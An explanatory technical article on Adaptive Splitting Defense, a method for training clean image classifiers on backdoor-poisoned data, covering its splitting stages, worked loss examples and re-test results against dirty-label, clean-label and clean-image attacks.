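# Adaptive Splitting Defense (ASD): training a clean model on backdoored data by separating clean from poisoned examples

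## Backdoor poisoning and the idea of splitting the training data

Adaptive Splitting Defense (ASD) is a method for training a clean image classifier on data that an attacker may have tampered with. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, a paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR. In a backdoor attack, someone plants examples in the training data so that the finished model behaves normally until an input carries a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. The model then outputs the target class, which the attacker chose. ASD keeps the planted examples in the training data. At every epoch (one pass through the training data), it sorts the images into a clean pool and a polluted pool. It trains the model on both but uses labels only from the clean pool.

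### One attack, step by step

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a certain sticker on them. The same attack works on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. In Gao and colleagues' version, the attacker adds a 2×2-pixel square to the upper left corner of 2,500 images (5%) and changes their labels to class 3, "cat". An unsuspecting user then trains an ordinary network on the poisoned dataset.

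The square covers 4 of an image's 1,024 pixels, but it is far easier to learn than any feature of cats because it always looks the same and always comes with the same label. Without a defense, the trained network classified 94.9% of ordinary test images correctly and put 100% of the test images with the square into class 3.

Those two percentages are the measures on which researchers judge attacks and defenses alike. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, write it as

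$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\{C(G(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t\},$$

where $G$ adds the trigger to image $x$, $C$ is the classifier, $y$ is the true class and $y_t$ the target class. The condition after the bar matters when comparing papers. The formula in Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey of the field, leaves it out, and on CIFAR-10 a model that ignored the trigger and made no mistakes would then score 10%, simply because a tenth of the test images really are cats.

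An attacker can often succeed by poisoning much less than 5% of the training data. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, and four came close to 100% success at a poisoning rate (the share of training examples that are poisoned) of 0.5%, or 250 images. The backdoored model also does well on clean test images, so checking its accuracy on them will not reveal the backdoor.

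### Kinds of poison

BadNets is a dirty-label attack. It adds a trigger to images and changes their labels to the target class. Three other attacks repeatedly used to test ASD do the same with less noticeable triggers.

- Blend, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image; on CIFAR-10 Gao and colleagues used a Hello Kitty pattern at a tenth of full strength.
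- *WaNet* (2021) bends the image with a small, smooth warp that people rarely notice.
- IAB, from *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), uses a generator network to make a different trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image has no effect on another.

Someone inspecting the data carefully could still notice a dog labeled "cat". Clean-label attacks avoid this mismatch by altering only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels correct. The standard example is CLB, from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019). It first distorts the cat pictures slightly so that their usual features are hard to learn from, then adds the patch, which the network learns to rely on instead. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned data and succeed less often. Papers also tend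 to report the poisoning rate for these attacks as a share of the target class, so the 25% that Gao and colleagues used for CLB on CIFAR-10 means 1,250 images, or 2.5% of the dataset.

Clean-image attacks instead change labels and leave every image untouched. The best-known recent one is FLIP. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes how the attacker trains models on a conventionally backdoored copy of the data, records how their parameters change during training, and then searches for wrong labels on the clean images that would make a new model's parameters change in the same way. The wrong labels can come from several classes. In an attack meant to make a model classify trucks as deer, 1,209 of the 1,500 flipped labels were "deer" and the rest were other classes. A defense designed for poisoned examples that all share one label would miss some of the poison.

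### What each side can do

ASD assumes an attacker who supplies the training data and may change any of its images and labels, but cannot control the training procedure. This attacker is weaker than the one in *BadNets*, where the user outsources training and the attacker returns a trained model. The WaNet and IAB attacks also originally assumed some control over training, so Gao and colleagues had to adapt them by generating all the poisoned images in advance.

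The defender controls the training and can change it, but does not know which images are poisoned, how many there are, what the trigger looks like or which class is the target. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, treat this as the common setting for this line of work. ASD also needs a few images known to be clean, called seed images. The default is ten per class, which makes 100 for CIFAR-10. That is far fewer than the 2,500 clean images that Gao and colleagues gave to the repair methods they compared with ASD, but someone still has to make sure the seed images are clean.

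### Learning from an image without its label

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on some images with labels and others without. In *MixMatch* (2019), the variant that ASD uses by default, the model's own predictions on altered copies of an unlabelled image supply a guessed label, and training then pulls the model's output toward that guess. Gao and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

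$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_C} \mathcal{L}_s(x,y) + \lambda \sum_{x\in \mathcal{D}_P} \mathcal{L}_u(x).$$

The first sum runs over the clean pool and compares the model's output with the given labels. The second runs over the polluted pool and does not use the given labels. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second sum.

Suppose one of the 2,500 poisoned images shows a dog with a white square in the corner and has the label "cat". Only the label connects the square with cats. If the defender removes the label, a model that has learned from clean examples will probably guess "dog", because the other 1,020 pixels show one. Training on that guess teaches the model that a dog with a square is a dog. The image still helps the model learn about dogs, which it couldn't do if the defender deleted it.

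This works only if the guess is right. If the model has already learned the backdoor, it will guess "cat", and semi-supervised learning will then strengthen the link it was meant to break. So the clean pool has to be nearly free of poison early in training.

Clean-label poisoning poses a different problem. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* that when the trigger is on genuine images of the target class, a model can learn it as another feature of that class, with or without labels. This seems right in principle, because when a model correctly guesses "cat" for a patched cat, nothing in training pushes it to ignore the patch. Even so, Huang and colleagues' method, which also withholds labels, stopped one such attack, CLB, in their own tests.

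### Two earlier defenses

Gao and colleagues set out to improve on two methods. One of them, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), by Li and colleagues, is based on how quickly networks learn poisoned examples. Li and colleagues poisoned a tenth of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the training loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the given label. In every case the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six attacks the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

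Simply removing low-loss images early on does not work well, because some poisoned images keep a high loss and, as training continues, many clean ones reach a low loss too. ABL therefore widens the gap. For its first 20 epochs it replaces an example's ordinary loss $\ell$ with

$$\mathrm{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

When an example's loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. The loss on clean images ends up hovering around this threshold, while the loss on poisoned images falls too fast to be held there. At epoch 20, ABL isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. It keeps training on the rest and unlearns the isolated examples by changing the parameters to increase their loss, which weakens the link between trigger and target class. In Li and colleagues' formulation, unlearning runs alongside the remaining training. When Gao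 and colleagues re-ran ABL, they did the unlearning only in the last five epochs.

ABL isolates one percent of the training data, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10. Even if all 500 are poisoned, 2,000 of the 2,500 BadNets images stay in the data that ABL continues to train on. Li and colleagues accept this, arguing that a small sample is enough for unlearning because all the poisoned images rely on the same link between the trigger and one class. But ABL selects the images only once and doesn't correct its mistakes. When it isolates clean images, the model unlearns useful features, and Gao and colleagues blame this for ABL's loss of clean accuracy against WaNet.

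The decoupling-based defense (DBD), from Huang and colleagues, withholds the labels from the start. It has three stages:

1. For 1,000 epochs, the network learns features from the images alone. This is self-supervised learning; the particular method, SimCLR, trains the network to represent two distorted copies of one image alike and copies of different images differently.
2. DBD freezes those features and, for 10 epochs, fits a final linear layer on all the data, with the labels as given. The half of the examples with the lowest loss then count as credible.
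3. For 200 epochs, the whole network trains by semi-supervised learning, with labels for the credible half only.

The protection comes from the first stage. Huang and colleagues found that ordinary training makes poisoned images cluster together in the network's internal representation, while self-supervised training places them among images of their true class. The patched dog image is then grouped with other dogs, and its label "cat" looks like a labelling error. When they used features from ordinary training instead and kept the later stages, the BadNets trigger went back to working every time.

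To pick out such errors, DBD uses symmetric cross-entropy, a loss from research on noisy labels that ASD later adopted. This loss adds a reversed term to the usual cross-entropy, equal to $C(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the stated label and $C$ is a constant. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, examined the two parts separately and concluded that the reversed term accounts for most of the separation between clean and poisoned examples.

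DBD is slow. Gao and colleagues measured 30,000 seconds on CIFAR-10 for its self-supervised epochs alone, compared with 3,200 seconds for all of ABL. DBD's second stage can also implant the backdoor, because it fits the linear layer on all the data, including the poisoned labels. Gao and colleagues give this as the reason DBD failed against IAB.

### One framework for all three

Gao and colleagues observe that both methods divide the data into a clean pool and a polluted pool, but differ in how they first fill the pools, whether they revise them, and what they do with the polluted one.

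| Method | Starting the pools | Revising them | Using the polluted pool | Looks for hard clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | Fast: lowest-loss 1% after 20 epochs | No | Unlearns it | No |
| DBD | Slow: after 1,010 epochs | Yes, in its last stage | Trains on it without labels | No |
| ASD | Fast: from ten seed images per class | Yes, every epoch | Trains on it without labels | Yes |

ASD thus uses the polluted pool the same way DBD does, but replaces DBD's long preparation with the seed images. The last column concerns hard clean images, which are unpoisoned images that the current model still misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. ASD recovers them in a separate step late in training.

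In DBD and ASD, putting a poisoned image in the clean pool is a worse error than putting a clean image in the polluted pool, because the poisoned image teaches the model the backdoor, while the clean image loses little more than its label. Huang and colleagues state that they aim only to keep poisoned images out of the clean pool, not to separate the data accurately. This is why both methods can withhold half of the labels.

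### Why the same poison can have low loss or high loss

ABL uses low loss as a sign that an image is poisoned, while DBD and ASD use it as a sign that an image is clean. Both can be right because an example's loss also depends on the model.

The patched dog labeled "cat" has a cross-entropy loss of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to "cat". ABL's model has trained on the poisoned labels and learned that the square means "cat", so it might give $p = 0.99$, for a loss of 0.01. ASD's model has trained mostly on correct labels, so it might classify the image as a dog and give $p = 0.01$, for a loss of 4.6.

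In Gao and colleagues' measurements on BadNets, most clean images had a loss near zero after ASD's first two stages, while the poisoned images had a high loss. The researchers then trained a copy of the model for one epoch on all the data, including the poisoned labels, and the losses of the poisoned images dropped to zero.

Researchers disagree about which kind of model better detects poisoned examples. Zhao and Wressnegger argue for a deliberately backdoored one, because a backdoor is easier to learn than ten classes of photographs. Their defense, HARVEY, trains such a model to find the poisoned examples and then discards the model. HARVEY relies on the same assumption as ABL, that networks learn poisoned examples quickly, and an attacker can undermine this assumption. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025), the loss on poisoned images fell rapidly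 only when there was a single target class, and with ten target classes it was higher than the loss on clean images. Guo and colleagues got a similar effect by adding cover samples, which are images that carry the trigger but keep their correct label.

ASD's early sorting can work even if the model learns poisoned examples slowly, as long as their labels disagree with what the images show and the model has not yet learned the backdoor. The second condition is more fragile, because if enough poisoned images slip into the clean pool, the model trains on their labels, their loss falls, and they look cleaner at the next sorting.

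## How ASD sorts the data and trains the model, stage by stage

ASD guards against this feedback loop by starting with a clean pool small enough to check by hand. The pool grows slowly for 60 epochs, while the model is still bad at telling a wrong label from a difficult image, and then jumps to half the dataset. The running example is still 50,000 images, of which 2,500 carry the BadNets square and the label "cat". Gao and colleagues used the following schedule for CIFAR-10.

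| Stage | Ends at epoch | What goes into the clean pool | Size of the clean pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Seed images, plus the lowest-loss images of each class | Grows from 100 to about 1,200 |
| 2 | 90 | The lowest-loss half of the whole dataset | 25,000 |
| 3 | 120 | The half whose loss falls least in a trial training | 25,000 |

ASD recomputes the losses and rebuilds the clean pool every epoch, so an image added by mistake can drop out the next epoch. The seed images, however, stay in the clean pool throughout stage 1. After each sort, the model trains on both pools for one epoch.

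### Training on the two pools

The training step uses *MixMatch*, which makes two randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image in the polluted pool, averages the model's predictions on them, and sharpens the average. Sharpening raises each class probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. ASD uses $T = 0.5$, so each probability is squared before rescaling. If the averaged prediction for a patched dog were 0.6 dog, 0.3 cat and 0.1 horse, the sharpened prediction would be 0.78 dog, 0.20 cat and 0.02 horse.

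MixMatch then blends every image with another, picked at random from either pool, and blends their labels in the same proportion. For polluted images these are the guessed labels. The two losses on the blended images are

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \sum_{(x,q)} H(q, p_x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_u = \sum_{(u,\bar q)} \lVert p_u - \bar q \rVert_2^2,$$

where $p$ is the model's prediction, $q$ a given label, $\bar q$ a guessed one and $H$ the cross-entropy. ASD adds them with a weight of $\lambda = 15$ on $\mathcal{L}_u$. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, whereas the squared error between two sets of probabilities can't exceed 2, so a single bad guess does limited damage.

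A small clean pool is enough to train a decent model this way if its labels are correct. In its original CIFAR-10 experiments, which used a different network, *MixMatch* reached 89% accuracy with 250 labeled images and 94% with 4,000.

### The loss used for sorting

To rank the images, ASD uses symmetric cross-entropy, as DBD does. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) introduced the reversed term because, when labels are unreliable, the prediction may be the better guide to the true class. In that term the label and the prediction swap roles. For an image whose given label has probability $p$ under the model, the whole loss is

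$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SCE}} = -a \ln p + b\,C(1-p).$$

The constant $C$ replaces the logarithm of zero, which would otherwise make the reversed term infinite. According to Zhao and Wressnegger, the default weights for CIFAR-10 are $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$, so the reversed term dominates.

Huang and colleagues used this loss to train DBD's final layer on CIFAR-10 with 20% BadNets poison, and found a much wider gap between poisoned and clean images than with ordinary cross-entropy. ASD uses the loss only for sorting. Both terms of the loss fall as $p$ rises, so for any one model, ordinary and symmetric cross-entropy put the images in the same order, and stages 1 and 2 would select the same images with either. The choice matters in stage 3, where ASD compares the losses of two models.

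### Stage 1: growing the clean pool from the seeds

The pool starts with 10 seed images per class. ASD then adds the images with the lowest loss in each class, reselecting them every epoch and raising their number by 10 per class every five epochs. By the end of stage 1, each class has 10 seeds and 110 other images, for a total of 1,200 across all classes.

About a third of the roughly 7,500 images labeled "cat" are poisoned, but ASD needs only the 110 most cat-like ones. The model can misclassify most of the group as long as this top 1.5% are real cats. Until the model learns to associate the square with the label "cat", a patched dog would have to look more like a cat than almost every genuine cat in the dataset to be selected.

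Without stage 1, ASD would have to fill the pools at random. A random half of the dataset contains about 1,250 poisoned images, or 5% of the pool, and the model would train on all of them with the label "cat". BadNets had a 100% success rate against ordinary training at the same poisoning rate.

ASD also has to select images class by class. When Gao and colleagues instead added the same number of images from the whole dataset, regardless of class, accuracy collapsed during stage 1 because the classes became unbalanced. A model trained on ten images per class will learn some classes much more easily than others. If most of the images with the lowest losses come from those classes, so do most of the new training images, and the model gets still better at those classes while getting little training on the rest.

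### Stage 2: half the dataset at once

At epoch 60 the clean pool grows about twentyfold, to 25,000 images. The risk of adding poisoned images is lower than this jump suggests, because there are 47,500 clean images to choose from. The model can misjudge nearly half of them and still fill the pool with only clean images.

In stage 2, ASD ignores classes when ranking examples, whereas in stage 1 it selected them class by class. When Gao and colleagues kept the class-by-class selection in stage 2, the BadNets attack succeeded at a poisoning rate of 20%, which the normal version of ASD withstands. They explain that selecting by class brings more poisoned images from the target class into the clean pool.

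Suppose the attacker poisons 10,000 images from the other nine classes and labels them "cat". There are then 15,000 images labeled "cat", but only 5,000 show cats. Taking the best-ranked half of each class means accepting 7,500 images with that label, so at least 2,500 must be poisoned however good the ranking is. At a poisoning rate of 5%, only 7,500 images are labeled "cat", and the 3,750 accepted could all be genuine. In this example, taking half of each class makes it impossible to exclude every poisoned image once the poisoning rate exceeds 10%. Ranking the whole dataset together avoids this problem because no fixed number of images has to come from each class.

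The share does not have to be 50%. When Gao and colleagues varied it from 30% to 70%, using the same value in stages 2 and 3, accuracy stayed above 90% and attack success stayed below 5%.

Stage 2 can't find hard clean images. A cat photographed from an odd angle, for example, has a high loss, so ASD puts it in the polluted pool and removes its label. Without the label to correct the model, the loss stays high. When Gao and colleagues left out stage 3, accuracy was only about 80%.

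### Stage 3: the meta-split

Hard clean images and poisoned images both have a high loss at this point, because the model's predictions don't match their labels. But a model can learn the poisoned images faster, since they all share one shortcut, the square, while hard clean images are difficult for different reasons. ASD therefore briefly trains a copy of the model on all the data, with the labels as given, and checks which images' losses drop.

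The copy is called the virtual model. Starting from the current parameters $\theta$, its parameters $\theta'$ change by

$$\theta' \leftarrow \theta, \qquad \theta' \leftarrow \theta' - \beta\, \nabla_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f_{\theta'}(x), y\big),$$

where $f$ is the network and $\beta = 0.015$ the learning rate. The second step repeats, in batches of 128 images, for one pass through the dataset, which comes to 391 updates. ASD then calculates for each image

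$$\Delta = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SCE}}(f_{\theta}) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SCE}}(f_{\theta'}),$$

and the 25,000 images with the smallest $\Delta$ form the clean pool. An image whose loss went up has a negative $\Delta$ and so is among the first to enter. ASD discards the virtual model after each sorting.

This example uses three images labeled "cat": an ordinary cat, a cat half hidden behind a curtain, and a dog with the square in the corner of the image. The probabilities below are invented, and the losses are calculated from them using symmetric cross-entropy with the default weights and $C = 9.2$.

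| Image | Probability of "cat" before | Loss before | Probability of "cat" after | Loss after | Reduction $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clean | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard clean | 0.02 | 9.4 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.9 |
| Poisoned | 0.03 | 9.3 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 9.1 |

The loss reduction $\Delta$ easily separates the poisoned dog from the two cats. Both cats have a small $\Delta$, because the ordinary cat's loss was already low and the hidden cat remained difficult for the model. The dog's $\Delta$ is ten times as large as the hidden cat's. If ASD ranked the images by their loss before the trial, the dog would rank slightly ahead of the hidden cat, so any cutoff that included the cat would also include the dog. Ranking by loss after the trial would be even worse, because the dog then has the lowest loss of the three.

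The choice of loss also matters here. With ordinary cross-entropy, the same probabilities would give reductions of 1.6 for the hidden cat and 3.5 for the dog, which are much closer together. A harder cat whose probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 would have a reduction of 4.6, more than the dog's, even though the model still wouldn't predict its label. Under symmetric cross-entropy, its reduction is only about 0.6.

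Unlike the first two stages, the meta-split relies on ABL's assumption that networks learn poisoned examples quickly. If an attack's poisoned examples are slow to learn, they could stay out of the clean pool for the first 90 epochs and still enter it in the last 30.

The sorting worked well against the attacks that Gao and colleagues chose. They report that the "split rate" of poisoned images in the clean pool peaked at 1.2% over a whole run against WaNet. That could mean 1.2% of the pool (300 images) or 1.2% of the poisoned images (30). The meta-split also works outside ASD. When they added it to DBD, that method needed much less training to reach an accuracy above 91%, with attack success below 4%.

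### Tuning the trial training

The trial has to be long enough for the virtual model to learn the trigger but short enough that it learns little else. Gao and colleagues varied the trial's length, its learning rate and the number of layers it updates. A poor choice for any of the three can make the trial fail.

Clean accuracy drops if the trial runs for more than one epoch. With up to five epochs, the virtual model also starts to learn the hard clean images, so their losses fall and ASD keeps them out of the clean pool.

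A low learning rate also lowers accuracy. Gao and colleagues suspect that the virtual model then fails to learn even easy clean images, so the losses on these images hardly change and they take places in the pool that hard images could have had. Updating too few layers has the same effect.

Updating all the layers is riskier. Gao and colleagues tested this at a poisoning rate of 1%, where only 500 images carry the trigger. When they updated the whole network, clean images became easier to learn too, so their loss reductions were closer to those of the poisoned images. Enough poisoned images entered the clean pool for the model to learn the backdoor.

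A defender who gets these settings wrong will notice lost accuracy on clean test images but won't notice a backdoor. The settings also need some adjustment, and Gao and colleagues lowered the trial's learning rate to 0.01 for MobileNet, a smaller network, and raised it to 0.02 for the face dataset VGGFace2. A user could plant their own trigger in a copy of the data and check whether ASD removes it, but passing this test wouldn't guarantee protection against a different trigger.

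Gao and colleagues describe the trial differently in the paper and its supplement. In the paper, they use the Adam optimizer and update the last three layers. In the supplement, they use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and update half of the feature extractor plus the final linear layer.

The two accounts of the layers may well agree. ResNet-18, the network used for CIFAR-10, has an initial convolution, four groups of convolutional layers and a linear layer. If "layer" means one of the four groups or the linear layer, the last three layers are the linear layer and the last two groups, which make up half the extractor, as the supplement describes. The test of how many layers to update ranged from one to five, which fits this reading, since it counts five layers in total.

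The optimizers are harder to reconcile. SGD takes steps in proportion to the gradient, while Adam rescales the step for each parameter, so a learning rate of 0.015 is moderate for SGD and very high for Adam. Since the meta-split is sensitive to how strongly the trial changes the model, a reimplementation could behave differently depending on which description it follows. Before comparing results with the published ones, it is worth checking which optimizer the trial uses in the code Gao and colleagues released, which runs from `ASD.py` with the configuration file `baseline_asd.yaml`.

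### How many seed images, and from where

Stage 1 depends on the seeds, and ten per class is close to the minimum. Gao and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments with fewer seeds. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate, both in percent, for 10, 50 and 100 seeds in total.

| Attack | Accuracy, 10 seeds | Accuracy, 50 seeds | Accuracy, 100 seeds | Attack success, 10 seeds | Attack success, 50 seeds | Attack success, 100 seeds |
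|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 80.6 | 91.4 | 93.4 | 0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Blend | 92.5 | 86.8 | 93.7 | 99.1 | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| WaNet | 85.9 | 92.7 | 93.1 | 99.7 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| CLB | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

With a single seed per class, the Blend and WaNet attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. The Blend result is the most worrying because the model still classified 92.5% of clean images correctly and would have seemed sound. BadNets attacks never succeeded, but the model's accuracy was poor. Results against CLB were hardly affected. Fifty seeds prevented the outright failures, though Blend still succeeded about 10% of the time.

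The choice of seed images matters much less than the number of seeds. Gao and colleagues drew 100 seeds at random five times for each of the four attacks. Average accuracy was between 92.5% and 93.2%, average attack success was between 1.5% and 2.2%, and the standard deviations were all below one percentage point. They did not report this test with fewer seeds, where an unrepresentative image would presumably do more harm.

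The number of seeds grows with the number of classes. The traffic-sign dataset GTSRB has 43 classes, so it needs 430 seeds, and a dataset with a thousand classes would need 10,000. Someone has to verify that each seed is clean, because a poisoned one would stay in the clean pool, with its label, throughout stage 1.

The seeds can come from outside the suspect dataset. Gao and colleagues also ran ASD on CIFAR-10 using 100 seed images from ImageNet, a separate and much larger collection of photographs. Accuracy was about 92% and attack success stayed under 4%, both slightly worse than with seeds from CIFAR-10. This option helps defenders because it is usually easier to find a few trustworthy pictures of cats and trucks elsewhere than to prove that particular images in a suspect dataset are untouched.

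Shen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-perspective Splitting Defense*, consider any need for clean seeds untenable because of privacy concerns and scarce data. Their method also splits the dataset but uses no seeds, relying partly on knowledge of the target class, which they regard as easier to obtain. The objection seems overstated for ten everyday classes, since anyone could collect 100 suitable images in a day or two. It is stronger for medical scans or faces, where a trustworthy example may require a specialist's diagnosis or a person's consent.

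## Results against dirty-label, clean-label and clean-image attacks

Gao and colleagues tested ASD on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and 30 classes of ImageNet, with the same six attacks on each. Five were dirty-label attacks: BadNets, Blend, WaNet, IAB and Refool (whose trigger looks like a window reflection). The sixth, CLB, was a clean-label attack. They tested no clean-image attacks. Each cell below gives average clean accuracy, then average attack success rate, both in percent.

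| Dataset | No defense | ABL | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2 / 99.4 | 88.7 / 2.1 | 91.5 / 17.0 | 93.3 / 1.1 |
| GTSRB | 97.4 / 99.9 | 95.9 / 0.6 | 90.8 / 33.4 | 97.0 / 0.1 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 80.0 / 90.1 | 80.2 / 0.5 | 82.0 / 18.4 | 82.7 / 0.3 |

With ASD, none of the six attacks succeeded more than 1.7% of the time on any dataset. On ImageNet, models trained with ASD or DBD were more accurate than undefended ones, probably because both methods use semi-supervised learning.

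ABL's scores look better than a defender could expect in practice. For each attack, Gao and colleagues tried six values of ABL's loss threshold and reported the best result. A defender can't run that search, because picking the best value requires test images with the attacker's trigger. ASD used the same settings against every attack.

DBD's averages combine near-perfect results with complete failures. It stopped most attacks, but IAB succeeded 100% of the time on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and Blend succeeded almost every time on GTSRB and ImageNet.

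ASD took 9,990 seconds (under three hours) to train on CIFAR-10, compared with 3,200 for ABL and 45,850 for DBD. Six ABL runs, one for each threshold, would take 19,200 seconds. On the ImageNet subset, ASD took seven and a half hours and DBD more than two and a half days.

Gao and colleagues also varied the attacks on CIFAR-10. Against ASD, BadNets, Blend and WaNet succeeded at most 3.9% of the time at poisoning rates from 1% to 20%. An attack designed to make the model label each class as the next one succeeded 3.6% of the time. ASD reached 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any poison, so using it as a precaution reduces accuracy only slightly.

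### Re-tests by other researchers

Three other groups have re-run ASD on CIFAR-10, each while proposing a rival defense. Chen and colleagues were introducing a method called PIPD. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, introduced CGD, and Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, introduced ABCS. Between them they added several attacks that the 2023 averages don't cover:

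- SSBA (2021) is a dirty-label attack that hides a different, nearly invisible trigger in each image. Gao and colleagues ran it separately from their six main attacks.
- BPP (2022), also dirty-label, reduces the number of colors in an image and disguises the change with dithering.
- SIG (2019) is a clean-label attack that lays wavy stripes over images of the target class.
- CTRL (2023) is a clean-label attack from *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-Supervised Learning*.
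- GCB (2026) is a clean-image attack, like FLIP. It comes from Xu and colleagues themselves and uses a generative model to find a good trigger.

The table shows how often each attack succeeded against ASD, in percent. A dash means the group didn't report that attack. Xu and colleagues call CLB "LC", and Chen and colleagues call it "CL".

| Attack | Kind | Gao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Zhao and Wressnegger |
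|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Dirty-label | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Blend | Dirty-label | 1.6 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| SSBA | Dirty-label | 2.1 | – | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| WaNet | Dirty-label | 1.7 | 2.3 | 8.8 | 17.3 |
| IAB | Dirty-label | 1.3 | 1.4 | 19.8 | 2.3 |
| BPP | Dirty-label | – | – | 99.4 | – |
| CLB | Clean-label | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| SIG | Clean-label | – | 0.6 | 99.5 | – |
| CTRL | Clean-label | – | – | 89.3 | – |
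| FLIP | Clean-image | – | – | 62.2 | – |
| GCB | Clean-image | – | – | 100.0 | – |

All four groups found that ASD stops BadNets, and CLB's attack success rate never reached 10%. Xu and colleagues reported all of the serious failures. These involved five attacks, four of which no other group tested.

### Why the averages differ

Across all attacks, Xu and colleagues measured an average success rate of 45.7% against ASD, while Zhao and Wressnegger measured 8.8%. Most of the gap comes from the choice of attacks. On the six attacks included in both re-tests, Xu and colleagues measured an average of 8.8% and Zhao and Wressnegger 5.0%. The five attacks that only Xu and colleagues ran averaged 90% success. Zhao and Wressnegger also tested a trigger made of smooth, low-frequency patterns, which succeeded 5.7% of the time, and Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to evade this type of defense.

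The poisoning rate and target class can't explain the gap. Both groups poisoned 5% of the data, or half of the target class for clean-label attacks, and chose class 0, "airplane", as the target. The networks differed slightly. Zhao and Wressnegger used ResNet-18, and Xu and colleagues used a variant called PreActResNet18.

These settings differ from the main 2023 tests, where the target was "cat" and CLB poisoned a quarter of the class. But Gao and colleagues also tested CLB with class 0 as the target, where it succeeded 0.7% of the time, and with half of the target class poisoned, where it succeeded 0% of the time. Attack success also stayed below 5% on other networks, including VGG-11 and DenseNet-121.

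Chance probably accounts for some of the remaining differences. Zhao and Wressnegger ran each attack five times, and the standard deviation of WaNet's success rate was 21.2 percentage points, above the average of 17.3%. Since the success rate can't be negative, one or two runs with high rates must have pulled the average up. For example, four runs at about 8% and one at 55% would give roughly these figures.

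In Gao and colleagues' five runs with different seed images, WaNet averaged 2.0% with a standard deviation of 0.7. It isn't clear why their results were so much steadier. They found that WaNet and CLB are the attacks most likely to break ASD when the clean pool grows too quickly in stage 1, so a bad run may go wrong early. Clean accuracy varied by only 0.4 points in Zhao and Wressnegger's WaNet runs, so it wouldn't reveal a bad run, and anyone who trains a model with ASD only once can't tell whether theirs was bad.

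### Why correct labels are a problem for ASD

ASD detects poisoned examples by finding labels that don't match their images, but in a clean-label attack every label matches. Suppose the attacker adds SIG's stripes to a photograph of a cat that is already labeled "cat". A model that hasn't learned the stripes may recognize the cat and give that label a probability of 0.9. With the default weights, the symmetric cross-entropy loss is about 0.9, compared with 9.3 for the patched dog labeled "cat". In stages 1 and 2, ASD can therefore mistake the striped cat for a clean image and put it in the clean pool with its label.

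The meta-split, which selects the images whose loss falls least in a trial training run, has the same difficulty. The striped cat's loss starts at 0.9, so it can't fall by more than that, however quickly the virtual model learns the stripes. In the earlier example, the half-hidden clean cat's loss fell by 0.9, and the patched dog's fell by ten times as much.

Moving the cat image with the striped trigger to the polluted pool, where its label is removed, may not help either, because a model can learn the stripes as a feature of cats without the label. The CTRL attack, for example, was built for self-supervised learning, which uses no labels.

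An experiment by Xu and colleagues supports this explanation. Their defense uses CLIP, a public model that learned from a very large collection of captioned images and can classify photographs without further training. CLIP hadn't trained on the poisoned dataset, so it hadn't learned the attacker's trigger from it. When they sorted the data only by CLIP's loss on the given labels, clean-image attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time on average, and the dirty-label groups averaged less than 5%. Clean-label attacks succeeded 46.4% of the time.

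However, Chen and colleagues got the opposite result for SIG. In their test, ASD kept 99.3% of the striped images out of the clean pool, and the attack succeeded 0.6% of the time. The attack was just as strong in both studies, succeeding 94% to 95% of the time against an undefended model. Perhaps the stripes in Chen and colleagues' images were strong enough to stop the model from recognizing the object underneath, which would give even a correctly labeled image a high loss. Neither group investigated the discrepancy, so it would be unwise to rely on ASD against SIG until someone does.

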